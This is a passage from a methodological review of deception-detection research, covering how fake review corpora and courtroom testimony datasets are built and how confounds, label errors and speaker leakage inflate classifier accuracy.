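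The divergence figure for the paid fakes also looks too high. The list of most distinctive words gives "we" a probability of about 0.00012 in these reviews, or roughly five uses in all 400. Yet the two fakes that Ott and colleagues printed as examples, one in 2011 and one in 2012, together contain "we" six times. An error in counting or processing probably made common words look almost absent from the fakes, which would inflate the divergence. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the paid fakes are easier to separate from genuine reviews, since Mukherjee and colleagues closely reproduced Ott's result.

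### How reviewers behave, and whether to trust the filter

Since the wording of reviews worked poorly, Mukherjee and colleagues turned to the people who posted them. They measured five things about each reviewer:

- the most reviews posted in one day
- the share of reviews with four or five stars
- the average length of a review
- how far the reviewer's ratings were from other people's ratings of the same business
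- how similar the reviewer's two most similar reviews were

Three-quarters of the people with a filtered review had posted at least six reviews in a day, while 90 per cent of other reviewers had never posted more than three. People with filtered reviews also repeated themselves more, and their ratings differed more from those of other customers.

These five measures alone gave 83 per cent accuracy for both hotels and restaurants. Adding n-grams raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent for hotels and 86.1 per cent for restaurants. The same test is impossible on the paid fakes, because the workers each wrote one review for a study and have no reviewing history.

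When labels come from a filter, a classifier may score highly only because it has learned to reproduce the filter's decisions. The risk is greater with Yelp's labels because Yelp keeps its filtering method secret and may itself use reviewer behaviour.

Mukherjee and colleagues note that Yelp admits its filter hides some honest reviews, but they defend it on four grounds. Filtered reviews differ in wording from unfiltered ones. The people who write them behave in ways that seem unlikely for honest customers. The link between filtering and each of these behaviours is statistically significant. Yelp would hardly have kept an ineffective filter running since 2005. The researchers also left out features that filtering itself could affect, such as "useful" votes, which a hidden review has little chance of receiving.

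This reply is only partly convincing. Leaving out those votes deals with one kind of circularity, but the filter may still have used posting rates or repeated text. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that it probably relies on behaviour. If so, we would expect the 86 per cent accuracy and the statistical test results even if many of the labels were wrong. The better argument is that posting six reviews in a day is suspicious in itself, although it doesn't show that any particular review is false.

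Label errors could explain much of the accuracy gap between the two datasets, but they explain the failed transfer less well. By the formula for label errors given earlier, a classifier with a true accuracy of 88.8 per cent would score 67.6 per cent if 27 per cent of the labels were wrong. The error rate can't be above 32.4 per cent, because even a perfect classifier would then score below 67.6. Even at that limit, a classifier that was 88.8 per cent accurate on real fakes would score about 64 per cent on Yelp, whereas the classifiers trained on paid fakes scored 53 to 55. This reasoning assumes that the filter's errors are unrelated to wording, which may not be true. Repeating the test with labels that don't come from a filter would be more convincing.

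### Book reviews that authors admitted buying

*Fake opinion detection* (Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues, 2020) takes such labels from a scandal over Amazon book reviews. In 2011 and 2012, newspapers reported that some authors had bought glowing reviews of their books, and a woman who wrote reviews for money described her work under her own name. The researchers collected 776 reviews, made up of hers and the five-star reviews of books by four authors who had admitted buying reviews. For comparison, they collected 776 reviews of books by authors who had no need to buy them, such as Rudyard Kipling and Stephen King.

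They then paid online workers to write 1,552 fake reviews of the same books, one for each review in the original collection. They could now train classifiers on different fakes and test them on the same Amazon reviews. Each classifier below used only the text and learned from genuine Amazon reviews and the fakes in the first column.

| Fakes used in training | Accuracy on bought and genuine Amazon reviews |
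|---|---|
| Bought Amazon reviews | 89.6% |
| Crowdsourced reviews of the books with bought reviews | 75.8% |
| Crowdsourced reviews of the books with genuine reviews | 50.8% |

The last two rows differ only in which books the paid workers wrote about. When they wrote about the books with bought reviews, the classifier could learn to recognise those books and use this in the test. When they wrote about the same books as the genuine reviews, it had to rely on other cues, and these were useless on Amazon, where it flagged 290 of the 776 bought reviews and 277 of the 776 genuine ones.

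The books probably also contributed to the 89.6 per cent. The bought reviews often mention "John" and "Locke", the name of one of the authors, which a lie detector should not depend on. Ratings may have contributed too. All but one of the bought reviews had five stars, compared with 63 per cent of the genuine ones, so detecting enthusiasm could have improved the classifier's result.

In another test, Fornaciari and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the bought reviews from crowdsourced reviews of the same books. The classifier was right 85.9 per cent of the time, even though both groups were fake. Part of the difference may come from careless work, because "yes yes yes" appears 140 times in the crowdsourced reviews of the other books. But researchers who use crowdsourced lies have to accept some carelessness, so it is part of the problem with using those lies as a substitute.

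These labels may also be wrong in places, because an author who buys reviews may have real admirers, and some of the five-star reviews counted as bought could be theirs. But the labels don't depend on Yelp's filter, and the results are much the same as with labels that do. Once a classifier can't identify fakes by the books they discuss, training on crowdsourced fakes gives chance accuracy on real-world ones.

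### Fakes by people who know the business

Paid crowd workers differ from real fakers in their knowledge and motives. A hotel owner who wants a fake review can ask an employee who knows the hotel. For *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2014), Li, Ott and colleagues therefore collected fakes from employees. Two people at each of seven hotels wrote ten positive reviews of their own hotel and ten negative reviews of its biggest local competitor. Waiters and cooks wrote 120 positive reviews of their own restaurants, and 15 doctors wrote 32 positive reviews of themselves. The researchers compared these with crowdsourced fakes and customer reviews of the same kinds of business.

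A classifier using single words distinguished paid workers' hotel reviews from customers' with 81.8 per cent accuracy, and employees' from customers' with 79.9 per cent. It also distinguished employees' reviews from paid workers' with 76.2 per cent accuracy, although both groups were lying. The figures for employees may be too high, because only 14 employees wrote the 280 employee reviews, and Li and colleagues do not report keeping each person's reviews in the same fold. The classifier may therefore have learned individual writing habits.

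The employees' reviews also help to explain why customers' reviews contain more spatial detail than paid fakes. Employees included plenty of spatial detail when they praised their own hotel, as customers did, but left it out when they attacked a competitor. A lack of spatial detail therefore seems to show that the writer doesn't know the hotel, as is common among paid fakers, rather than that the writer is lying.

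Li and colleagues found that employees and paid workers both exaggerated and both used "I" and "my" more than customers did. Their positive reviews were more positive than customers' were, and their negative reviews more negative. These shared cues are better candidates for general signs of a fake review, but both groups wrote their fakes at a researcher's request, and the employees may have felt less guilt or risk than someone deceiving real customers.

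The researchers also trained a classifier on customer reviews and paid fake reviews of Chicago hotels and tested it on reviews of other subjects. Its accuracy was 79.9 per cent for New York hotels, 78.5 per cent for Chicago restaurants and 55.0 per cent for doctors. Classifiers based on LIWC categories or parts of speech did no better on doctor reviews, labelling nearly all of them deceptive. Li and colleagues suggest that both honest and fake reviews of doctors contain more of the features that mark a fake hotel review.

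A different model partly fixed this. It treats the frequency of each feature as a general background rate plus separate adjustments for the subject, the sentiment and the type of writer. A feature that is common in all doctor reviews then counts less as evidence of lying. With LIWC categories, this model reached 64.7 per cent on doctor reviews. It needed the subject of the reviews as an input, but a website would normally have that information.

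A classifier trained on paid fake reviews of hotels kept most of its accuracy on restaurant reviews when the fakes still came from paid workers, but lost nearly all of it on reviews of the same 20 hotels when the fakes came from Yelp. The source of the fakes mattered more than the topic here, although the result on doctor reviews shows that a change of topic alone can ruin a classifier.

### Recruited customers

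A platform can look for fake reviews in data that outsiders can't see. Mukherjee and colleagues mention network addresses, mouse movements and links between accounts as signals that Yelp could be using. Researchers without such data have turned to public information, such as dates and purchase labels.

Fornaciari and colleagues labelled all 6,759 reviews in their Amazon collection using three warning signs: the review was posted within two days of another review of the same book, the reviewer used a nickname, and the purchase was not confirmed. A majority vote among these signs marked 67 per cent of the reviews as fake and agreed with the known labels only 53 per cent of the time. An algorithm that also estimated how reliable each sign was agreed 69 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on that algorithm's labels, using both the text and the three signs, reached 72.2 per cent. That is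 well below 89.6 per cent, but the method did not require crowdsourced fakes or confessions.

Fakers can adapt to signs like these. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) studies campaigns that recruit reviewers through social media, including Facebook groups run by brokers. The recruits are real people who buy the product, so their reviews carry the confirmed-purchase label that Fornaciari and colleagues treated as reassuring. They can also describe the product from experience, as hotel employees can describe their own hotel.

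Using only public data, the method found 92.2 per cent of the recruited reviewers whom the researchers had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 were for products that brokers had advertised in the Facebook groups. Among Amazon reviews from 2023, it placed nearly a fifth of five-star reviews, and about an eighth of those with a confirmed purchase, in what Overgoor and colleagues call high-evidence recruitment structures.

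These last two figures are estimates of how many reviews fit suspicious patterns, and some of those reviews may be honest. The 92.2 per cent is recall, so it doesn't show how often the method flags ordinary customers. But the method has an advantage over the Yelp study because the recruitment posts are evidence of faking that doesn't come from a platform's filter.

Recruited reviews also make it less clear what a text classifier should look for, because they may contain no false sentences. A recruit may own the product, describe it accurately and even like it. The review still deceives readers by giving the impression that the reviewer chose and reviewed the product independently.

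### Reviews written by language models

Language models also weaken the connection between wording and deception. In 2016, Hovy used text-generating models to produce fake reviews and tested detectors on them, which Fornaciari and colleagues believe was the first experiment of this kind. Since then, language models have become good enough to write a convincing hotel review from a few notes, and honest customers can use them as easily as fakers can.

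A machine-written review can be truthful. A guest who stayed at a hotel might give a model notes on the small room and the good breakfast and ask for a paragraph in better English. If the guest agrees with the result, posting it deceives nobody about the hotel. A faker might give the same model the hotel's website and a few genuine reviews, and get back a paragraph with the details about bathrooms and floors that the paid workers of 2011 left out. Another faker might write a review without using a model. A program that detects machine-written text would flag the honest guest's review and miss the second faker's.

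Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could flag many honest reviews if it were used to find fake ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and language models wrote 40 of the fakes. Suppose 20 per cent of the 950 honest reviewers also used a model, which makes 190 reviews. The detector would flag 230 reviews, of which only 40 would be fake, so its precision for fake reviews would be 17 per cent.

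Training a classifier on machine-written fakes and older human-written reviews would repeat the problem with the paid workers. The classifier could score well by recognising the language model's style, and then flag honest customers who had used one. A fairer dataset would include honest and false reviews written with the same language model, and both kinds written by hand. Its labels would have to come from evidence outside the text, such as a record of the stay or proof that somebody paid for the review.

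## Separating signs of lying from signs of where the data came from

A confound is a difference between the truthful and deceptive texts in a dataset that comes from how researchers collected them and not from lying. Suppose a researcher copies 100 genuine phone reviews from a shopping website and pays 100 people to invent fake ones. Sixty of the genuine reviews mention delivery, because the customers ordered their phones online, but only five of the fakes do. A rule that labels a review truthful if it mentions delivery and deceptive otherwise gets 60 genuine reviews and 95 fakes right, an accuracy of 77.5 per cent. Cross-validation would not expose the problem. But if the researcher paid another 100 people to review their own phones honestly, and they mentioned delivery as rarely as the other paid writers, the rule would label 95 of these honest reviews deceptive.

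Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews, the most reused data in the field, have the same structure. Loconte and colleagues found them in 74 of 289 reports and warned that the scores may have been inflated because the genuine and fake reviews came from different sources.

Genuine and fake reviews in such a dataset differ in at least two ways besides honesty. One is where they come from, which researchers call data origin. The other is ownership, because the genuine reviewers have used the product and the paid writers usually have not. Soldner and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how much each difference helps a classifier.

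### An experiment with smartphone reviews

The researchers recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Smartphone owners named the phones they had liked most and least and rated each from one to five stars. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to review a phone honestly or to write the opposite of what they thought. Other participants each wrote two fake reviews, one positive and one negative, of phones from brands they had never owned. They could look the phones up online but could not paste text into the survey.

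For comparison, the researchers collected Amazon reviews with a confirmed purchase and assumed these were truthful and came from owners. They tried to match each participant's review with an Amazon review of the same phone with the same rating, but often could not. Of the 2,084 Amazon reviews, 1,060 were about a different model of the same brand and 127 were about a phone from a randomly chosen brand.

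The researchers dropped participants' reviews that were not in English, and those whose writers could not say afterwards whether they had been told to lie. They also removed 29 reviews whose wording contradicted their rating. This left 711 truthful and 650 fake reviews by owners, 723 fake reviews by non-owners, and the Amazon reviews.

Honesty, ownership and origin can combine in eight ways, and the experiment covers four. The other four are missing because people can't honestly describe using a phone they have never had, and because nobody knew which Amazon reviews were fake.

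The classifier used single words, word pairs, parts of speech and LIWC categories, but not the length of the review. Soldner and colleagues removed features that did not vary within one of the groups, such as words that a group never used, so that the classifier could not rely on phrases specific to Amazon's website. This left only about 400 single words and fewer than 60 word pairs. The classifier, Extra Trees, combined the predictions of 100 decision trees, each of which applied a branching series of yes-or-no tests to the features. The researchers scored it by ten-fold cross-validation on equal numbers of reviews from each group, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

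| What differs | Groups compared | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Owners' fakes and owners' truthful reviews | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Ownership | Non-owners' fakes and owners' fakes | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Origin | Owners' truthful reviews and Amazon reviews | 88.3% | 85.2% |
| Honesty and ownership | Non-owners' fakes and owners' truthful reviews | 66.2% | 74.2% |
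| Honesty and origin | Owners' fakes and Amazon reviews | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | Non-owners' fakes and Amazon reviews | 88.1% | 87.3% |

The classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time when it had to separate participants' writing from Amazon customers' writing by origin alone. Both groups were supposedly truthful, so there were no lies to detect. It used words that all the groups used. Participants wrote "smartphone" and "camera" more often and used more commas, while Amazon customers used more personal pronouns and more words about other people. Soldner and colleagues suggest that the customers were writing more about delivery, refunds and customer support.

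Mismatched phones probably explain little of this. Accuracy was about the same in both comparisons, even though three-quarters of the Amazon reviews chosen to match owners' truthful reviews were about a different phone, compared with about a fifth of those chosen to match non-owners' fakes.

### How much of a 90 per cent score could come from collection

A classifier trained on genuine reviews from a website and fakes from paid writers could owe nearly all of its accuracy to where the reviews came from, and might reach 85 to 88 per cent without detecting any sign of lying. When the participants' reviews were also fake and by non-owners, accuracy was 0.2 points lower for positive reviews and 2 points higher for negative ones.

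This does not prove that the hotel classifier worked that way, since the product, website, paid writers and type of classifier were all different. But the Boulder corpus also supports that explanation. Salvetti and colleagues paid workers to write both the truths and the fabrications, and got much lower accuracy than on the hotel reviews. The pooled data of Loconte and colleagues offer weaker support. Their statistical model predicts 96.5 per cent accuracy for datasets that mix different kinds of source and 62.0 per cent for offline experiments, but only six reports used mixed sources.

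Subtracting 60 from 88 doesn't give the confounds' exact share of the score, because the effects of honesty, ownership and origin can't simply be added together. For positive reviews, honesty alone is worth 10 points above chance, ownership 13 and origin 38, and adding all three to 50 would give an accuracy above 100 per cent. The "overestimation" of up to 46 per cent that Soldner and colleagues report doesn't measure that share either. It expresses the same 28-point difference as a ratio (88.1 is 46 per cent more than 60.3).

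Several cues can point to the right label for the same review, but that still counts as only one correct answer. Suppose an origin cue gives the right label for 88 per cent of reviews and an unrelated sign of lying does so for 60 per cent. When the two disagree, the origin cue is more likely to be right, so a classifier that has both should always follow it and will still score 88 per cent. The sign of lying beats chance by ten points on its own but adds nothing to the stronger cue. A high score on confounded data is therefore no evidence that the texts contain signs of lying, but it doesn't show that they lack them either.

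Soldner and colleagues were surprised that accuracy was no higher when reviews differed in both honesty and origin than when they differed only in origin. They suggest that some of the Amazon reviews were fake, which would make them more like the participants' fake reviews. That is possible, but Fornaciari and colleagues found that bought and crowdsourced fakes are easy to tell apart. Overlap between the cues to lying and the cues to origin could also explain the result, even if none of the Amazon reviews were fake.

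### What the honesty comparison still leaves mixed together

Even the 60 to 70 per cent for honesty alone may overstate how well the classifier detects lying. Owners wrote truthful positive reviews about phones they liked and fake positive reviews about phones they disliked, so the classifier could be picking up differences between the phones. "iPhone" was among the strongest signs of a truthful positive review. Soldner and colleagues think honest reviewers were stressing the brand, but iPhone owners may just have been more likely to like their phones. The negative reviews in the Boulder corpus have the same problem.

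Star ratings may explain why negative reviews were easier to classify. The researchers counted three-star reviews as negative, and almost half of the truthful negative reviews had three stars. The fake ones all had one or two, as the instructions required. Part of the 69.9 per cent could therefore come from distinguishing mild complaints from harsh ones, and the truthful negative reviews had a more positive tone. When both groups of negative reviews were fakes with one or two stars, they were harder to classify than positive reviews.

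The study covers only one kind of product, and participants lied because a survey told them to, with nothing to gain from being believed. It also assumes that the Amazon reviews were truthful, which is doubtful because sellers can get confirmed-purchase labels on fake reviews by recruiting buyers, posting packages to random addresses or attaching old reviews to a new product. If many of the Amazon reviews were fake, the comparison for origin would also include some lying. This is unlikely to explain much of the 85 to 88 per cent, though, because the classifier did far worse at separating entirely fake reviews from entirely truthful ones when both came from Prolific.

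### Checks to run before trusting a score

The most direct check is to train a classifier to predict the source of a text instead of its label, using texts that all have the same label. Soldner and colleagues did this with truthful reviews. The check can't be run on the hotel data as it stands, because each source supplies only one label. It would first require paying workers to write honest reviews of hotels where they had stayed.

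Reading through both sets of texts is a poor substitute. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a fairly small neural network to recognise which of several large collections of web text a passage came from. The collections differed mainly in how their makers had filtered them. The network was highly accurate, and people did much worse.

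If a classifier can predict the source, a lie classifier could be using the same cues, but this does not show that it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of automated judges that look for the error in an AI agent's record of its work, makes this distinction. It tests whether a judge relies on a cue by moving the cue, leaving the error where it is, and checking whether the judge's answer changes. With phone reviews, a builder could replace "phone" with "smartphone" throughout an honest review and check whether the lie classifier's label changes. If a classifier fails to predict the source, a better one might still succeed. Predicting the source also cannot show whether the lies in the dataset resemble lies told elsewhere.

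Matching removes some differences between truthful and deceptive texts before training. For each deceptive text, the dataset's builder picks a truthful one about the same thing, with a similar length and the same rating. Some researchers mask topic words instead. But matching only deals with the differences the builder thought of. In the hotel data, it left the differences between the people who wrote the reviews. Matching can also remove real signs of lying. Salvetti and colleagues noticed that the kinds of review in their corpus differed in length, and kept the difference because they thought it was a genuine feature of deception.

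A better but more expensive solution is to collect truthful and deceptive texts by the same procedure, with the same recruitment, pay, form and time limit. Classifiers can perform poorly on data collected this way. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) suggests that earlier successes were largely due to how researchers collected their data, and reports that models which did well on established datasets performed near chance on the DeFaBel corpora. However, instructions can create new confounds, such as the liked and disliked phones in Soldner's study. Using one procedure also usually means telling people to lie, and instructed lies are less realistic.

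When each person writes several texts, the builder also has to put all of that person's texts in either the training data or the test data. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, make this easier by putting 41 datasets, with almost 388,000 statements, into one format that includes participant identifiers. Their search shows how hard it is to check older results. They identified 134 datasets and found 46 online. They wrote to 82 researchers about the other 88, and only three sent data.

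Inspecting a classifier's most heavily weighted words takes almost no effort. An author's name or a word like "refund" near the top of the list suggests that the classifier has learned to detect something other than lying. But the list can show nothing suspicious when the cue is spread thinly over hundreds of common words, as it probably was in the phone reviews. The presence of a word such as "iPhone" can also have more than one explanation.

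A combination of words can also be a cue, even when no single word is. Suppose half of the truthful reviews contain both "staff" and "lobby" and the other half contain neither, while half of the fakes contain only "staff" and the other half only "lobby". Each word is then equally common in truthful and fake reviews, but a classifier that considers the two together can label every review correctly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a task about pairs of sentences. The researchers put one code word in each sentence, chosen so that only the two together revealed the label. A model could get every answer right if it saw both sentences, but not if it saw only one.

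The last check is to train a classifier on features that should be useless. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, did this with five collections of recordings used to train programs that detect depression, Parkinson's disease and speech disorders. Classifiers that received only the silent parts often matched or beat those that received the full recordings. An earlier study of another collection had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100 per cent accuracy from silent segments alone. For text, a builder could train a classifier on only the punctuation, the date or the product's name. For recordings of people, the speaker's gender could be used, which *Can lies be faked?* (2022) describes as a bias that classifiers can exploit in a well-known set of courtroom videos.

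It takes judgement to decide which features should be useless for detecting lies. Even punctuation may be informative, since non-owners' fake phone reviews contained more exclamation marks than owners' truthful ones, and exaggeration may be a real sign of lying. A score near chance doesn't prove that the data is clean, because the confound may lie in features that the builder left out, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out in a survey of such tests.

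If features that should be useless for detecting lies still predict the labels, their accuracy is a better baseline than 50 per cent. Suppose a classifier that sees only punctuation labels 80 of 100 texts correctly, and one that sees all the words labels 84 correctly. The second classifier may have corrected four of the first's mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 14 and made ten new ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* therefore reports new mistakes as well as the overall difference, and someone building a classifier can do the same by comparing the two sets of results text by text.

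## Courtroom testimony

Lies told in court are more realistic than lies told on a researcher's instructions. *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known collection of court recordings, the Real-life Trial dataset. It contains 121 video clips with transcripts, and the researchers labelled 61 of them deceptive and 60 truthful. The average clip lasts 28 seconds and contains 66 words. The dataset is the smallest of the 14 that Velutharambath and Klinger gathered, but researchers still train on it, for instance in the competition *SVC 2026* (2026).

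According to the University of Michigan's press release, *Lie-detecting software uses real court case data* (2015), a program that used the speakers' words and gestures was up to 75 per cent accurate, while people did only slightly better than chance. The researchers had watched the clips and coded the gestures by hand, so the program did not have to detect them.

The clips show trials, police interrogations, and statements from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues explain in *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (2022) that the labels are based on the outcome of each case and on police evidence.

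| Who is speaking | Label |
|---|---|
| A defendant whom the court found guilty | Deceptive |
| A suspect denying a crime he committed | Deceptive |
| The same suspect, on facts the police had verified | Truthful |
| A witness whose account the police had verified | Truthful |
| A witness speaking in favour of a guilty suspect | Deceptive |
| A person cleared after a wrongful conviction | Truthful |

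### What a verdict shows about a statement

If a court rightly convicts a defendant who denied the crime, the denial was a lie. The verdict shows much less about the rest of the testimony. Jodi Arias, who appears in more clips than anyone else, admitted killing her former boyfriend but told the jury it was self-defence. The jury rejected that claim, but she could have been truthful about where she drove or when she arrived. Labels for witnesses are even less reliable, since someone who testifies for a guilty friend may believe the friend is innocent.

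Soon after the press release, the law blog The Faculty Lounge raised a broader objection in *Lie Detection Software Learns from Real Court Cases* (2015). The post argued that the program had only predicted whom a jury or judge would believe, and that the traits it found could be real signs of lying or just stereotypes about liars. If jurors convict partly because a defendant seems shifty, a classifier can score well by learning what jurors find shifty. Labels based on readers' impressions have the same problem, but it is milder here because courts also consider documents and physical evidence. A commenter pointed out that the post had overlooked the role of police evidence in the labels, and another, who was working as a special prosecutor, replied that police investigations can be just as unreliable as verdicts.

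Even if every label were correct, the speakers' roles would be a serious confound. Most of the rules in the table assign the deceptive label to people accused of a crime and the truthful label to witnesses and people already cleared. These groups talk about different things. In Şen and colleagues' two example transcripts, the truthful speaker describes a group of people being forced to lie on the floor while others search the house, and the deceptive speaker begins by denying any part in a woman's disappearance.

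The words that best separate the two groups follow the same pattern. "Not", "no", "never" and "any" are signs of deception, while "started", "through", "when" and "years" are signs of truth. Şen and colleagues observe that deceptive speakers focus on denying accusations and truthful ones on explaining past events. But an innocent defendant would also say "no" and "never". A classifier needs many examples of innocent people denying charges in court to learn to tell false denials from true ones. Acquittals could supply some, although an acquittal shows only that the prosecution did not prove its case.

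Şen and colleagues accept that a verdict can't show whether someone was lying at a particular moment, so they combined each person's clips and gave the person one label, deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. This fits the evidence better, but it changes the task from detecting lies to predicting who was found guilty. It also discards the few cases in which the same suspect had both truthful and deceptive clips, which were the dataset's best control for role and identity.

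### Recognising the speaker instead of the lie

The 121 clips come from 56 people by the original count, or 59 by Şen and colleagues' count. The clips are very unevenly distributed among these people. Of the 121, 21 are of Arias and 12 are of Andrea Sneiderman, according to Ryan's *AI Lie Detection*, a student project for a Stanford course on language processing.

If researchers assign clips to the training and test data at random, many people will appear in both. A classifier can then recognise a person in a test clip and repeat the label it learned for that person, which is called speaker leakage. Suppose all of Arias's clips had the same label, and so did all of Sneiderman's. A program that recognised the two women and guessed at random for everyone else would label their 33 clips correctly and about half of the other 88, for an accuracy of 64 per cent. Recognising more speakers would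 raise the accuracy further.

A classifier can recognize a speaker from the transcript alone. The deceptive transcript printed by Şen and colleagues mentions the missing woman, Laci, by name three times. A classifier that had learned to associate "Laci" with deception could label any other clip of the same man correctly without detecting a lie.

The uneven number of clips per person can also make a group trait, such as sex, a misleading cue. *Identity Unbiased Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction* (Ngô, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a face-based classifier's results on 116 of the clips separately for men and women. The figures imply that 44 of the 70 clips of women were deceptive, compared with 12 of the 46 clips of men. Labelling every clip of a woman deceptive and every clip of a man truthful would therefore have been right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per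 cent for the classifier.

This gender gap mostly disappears when each person counts once. Şen and colleagues list 11 of 23 women and 13 of 36 men as deceptive, so the same rule would be right for only 58 per cent of people. A few women with many deceptive clips probably account for most of the difference.

The reported signs of lying also changed between publications. The 2015 press release said that speakers gestured with both hands in 40 per cent of the lying clips and 25 per cent of the truthful ones, and that fillers such as "um" were more common in deception. In 2022 Şen and colleagues reported that truthful people moved their hands more, and that "um" was the strongest sign of truth among the words they listed. The findings may differ because the habits of a few people with many clips dominated the earlier figures.

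### Higher scores, and tests that separate speakers

Later studies reported much higher accuracy on the same clips. Şen and colleagues list results between 78 and 97 per cent. The researchers who reported 96 per cent warned that their system might have learned the peculiarities of a small dataset. Ryan cites a 2023 review of 81 papers, 17 of which used the trial data. Six of those 17 reported accuracy or AUC above 90 per cent. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for a system that combines several kinds of evidence.

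Scores like these can't be compared unless the researchers kept all clips of anyone in the test set out of the training data. Şen and colleagues found that two of the studies they listed, with accuracies of 84 and 97 per cent, had apparently not done this.

An earlier study tested two kinds of classifier on facial features, one clip at a time, after training them on all the other clips. It reported accuracies of 71 and 74 per cent. When Ngô and colleagues repeated the test and also removed the tested person's other clips from the training data, accuracy fell to 50 and 56 per cent. Removing those clips may not explain the whole drop, because they also discarded five unusable clips, removed bystanders' faces and balanced the training data. Classifiers that used facial expressions coded by hand still scored 67 and 71 per cent.

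Şen and colleagues provide the most useful results for text. They trained each classifier on 58 people, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 59. The table gives the best score among three types of classifier for each kind of evidence. The last row is the score for calling everyone truthful, the label given to 35 of the 59 people.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words, transcribed by people | 64.4% |
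| Words, transcribed by software | 71.8% |
| Variation in pitch | 71.2% |
| Facial displays, coded by people | 80.8% |
| Facial movements, measured by software | 61.6% |
| Coded facial displays and words | 78.5% |
| Coded facial displays, pitch and pauses | 83.1% |
| None: everyone called truthful | 59.3% |

With accurate transcripts, a classifier using only the words labelled 38 people correctly, just three more than it would have by calling everyone truthful. Adding the words to the coded facial displays lowered accuracy. So this dataset provides very little evidence that a text classifier can detect lies in court.

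The higher score with automatic transcripts is suspicious, because poor transcripts should make lies harder to detect. The software got about 60 per cent of the words wrong, recognised no speech for three people and included the interviewers' questions. The difference amounts to about four people and may be luck, but the classifier may also have used the questions, since a prosecutor cross-examining a defendant asks quite different questions from someone interviewing a freed prisoner.

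The best score, 83.1 per cent, is probably somewhat too high as well, because Şen and colleagues chose it from 24 combinations of features and classifiers after seeing how each performed on the test data. That score also required people to code the faces, and accuracy was at most 72.9 per cent when software did all the work. Belavadi, Zhou and colleagues got results only slightly above chance in *MultiModal Deception Detection*, using coded expressions from four-second pieces of the trial clips.

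Şen and colleagues also compared their system with three people who judged the same clips. These judges averaged 64.1 per cent from transcripts, almost the same as the classifier. However, every human score reported is a whole number of thirteenths (69.23 per cent is 9 out of 13, for example), which would be impossible if the scores covered all 59 speakers. They therefore appear to cover only 13 speakers, too few to show whether the system or the judges did better.

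### How precise a score on 121 clips can be

Even without speaker leakage, a score from so few clips is imprecise. If a classifier labels 75 per cent of 121 clips correctly, the usual 95 per cent interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 121) = 0.077

The accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 83 per cent. This calculation treats each clip as separate evidence, but a classifier that misjudges one clip of Arias will probably misjudge others. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance by

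1 + r(s − 1)

Here r is the correlation between the classifier's results (right or wrong) on two clips of the same person, and s measures how concentrated the clips are among a few people. The value of s is the sum of the squares of each person's number of clips, divided by the total number of clips.

Arias's 21 clips add 21², or 441, to the sum, and Sneiderman's 12 add 12², or 144. If the other 88 clips are spread as evenly as possible over the remaining 54 people, 34 people have two clips each and 20 have one, which adds 156. Then s = 741 / 121, or about 6.1. A less even spread would make s higher.

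| Correlation between clips of one person (r) | 95% interval around 75% |
|---|---|
| 0 | ± 8 points |
| 0.2 | ± 11 points |
| 0.5 | ± 15 points |
| 1 | ± 19 points |

The true correlation is unknown and depends on the classifier. If it were a moderate 0.5, a measured accuracy of 75 per cent would be compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. Counting people instead of clips avoids the problem but leaves a sample of only 59. The 64.4 per cent accuracy from transcripts then has a margin of error of 12 points either way, a range that easily includes the 59.3 per cent accuracy of calling everyone truthful.

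Ryan's project shows how much the choice of test clips can affect measured accuracy. He scored a simple, untrained model on ten random selections of 24 clips, and its accuracy ranged from 33 to 71 per cent. Ten rounds of 24 coin tosses would typically produce a range of about 30 points, and the range over 100 selections, 29 to 71 per cent, was no wider than coin tosses would give. Ryan suggests that clips of the same person may be related in a way that widens the range. They may well be, but his results are weak evidence for it.

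The project is more useful as a warning about selective reporting. Ryan trained the simple model on ten splits of the data, with no speaker in both the training and test sets. Its accuracy averaged 52 per cent but reached 75 per cent on the best split. A researcher who tried several splits and published only the best could report a respectable score for a classifier that had learned almost nothing.

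Ryan also tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 83.8 per cent from the transcripts. His copy of the model scored exactly 50 per cent on every split, which suggests that it failed to train, so this doesn't show that the published result was wrong. He found that letting the same speakers appear in both the training and test data made little difference. This doesn't show that such leakage is harmless, because his models learned almost nothing and so couldn't have learned to recognise speakers.

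### Labelling individual statements

Some court cases provide better labels because the court has to decide whether somebody lied. Fornaciari and Poesio used such cases for DeCour, a collection of statements by witnesses and defendants in Italian courts, drawn from trials for perjury and related offences. A murder verdict concerns the killing, so researchers have to infer which statements were lies, whereas a perjury judgment concerns the statements themselves. One person can therefore supply both true and false statements from the same hearing, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising the speaker or their role. The court can still be wrong, and its judgment may not cover everything the person said.

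DeCour preserves the dialogue, so researchers can also use it to test whether a classifier does better when it sees what came before a statement. In *BERTective* (2021), Fornaciari, Bianchi and colleagues found that only the speaker's own most recent words helped, while the questions put to the speaker did not. This makes sense if a lie runs over several sentences, because the previous sentence then contains more of the same lie. BERT alone was not enough to improve on earlier results. Velutharambath and Klinger note that the improvement came from adding attention layers, which learn how much weight to give each part of the text.

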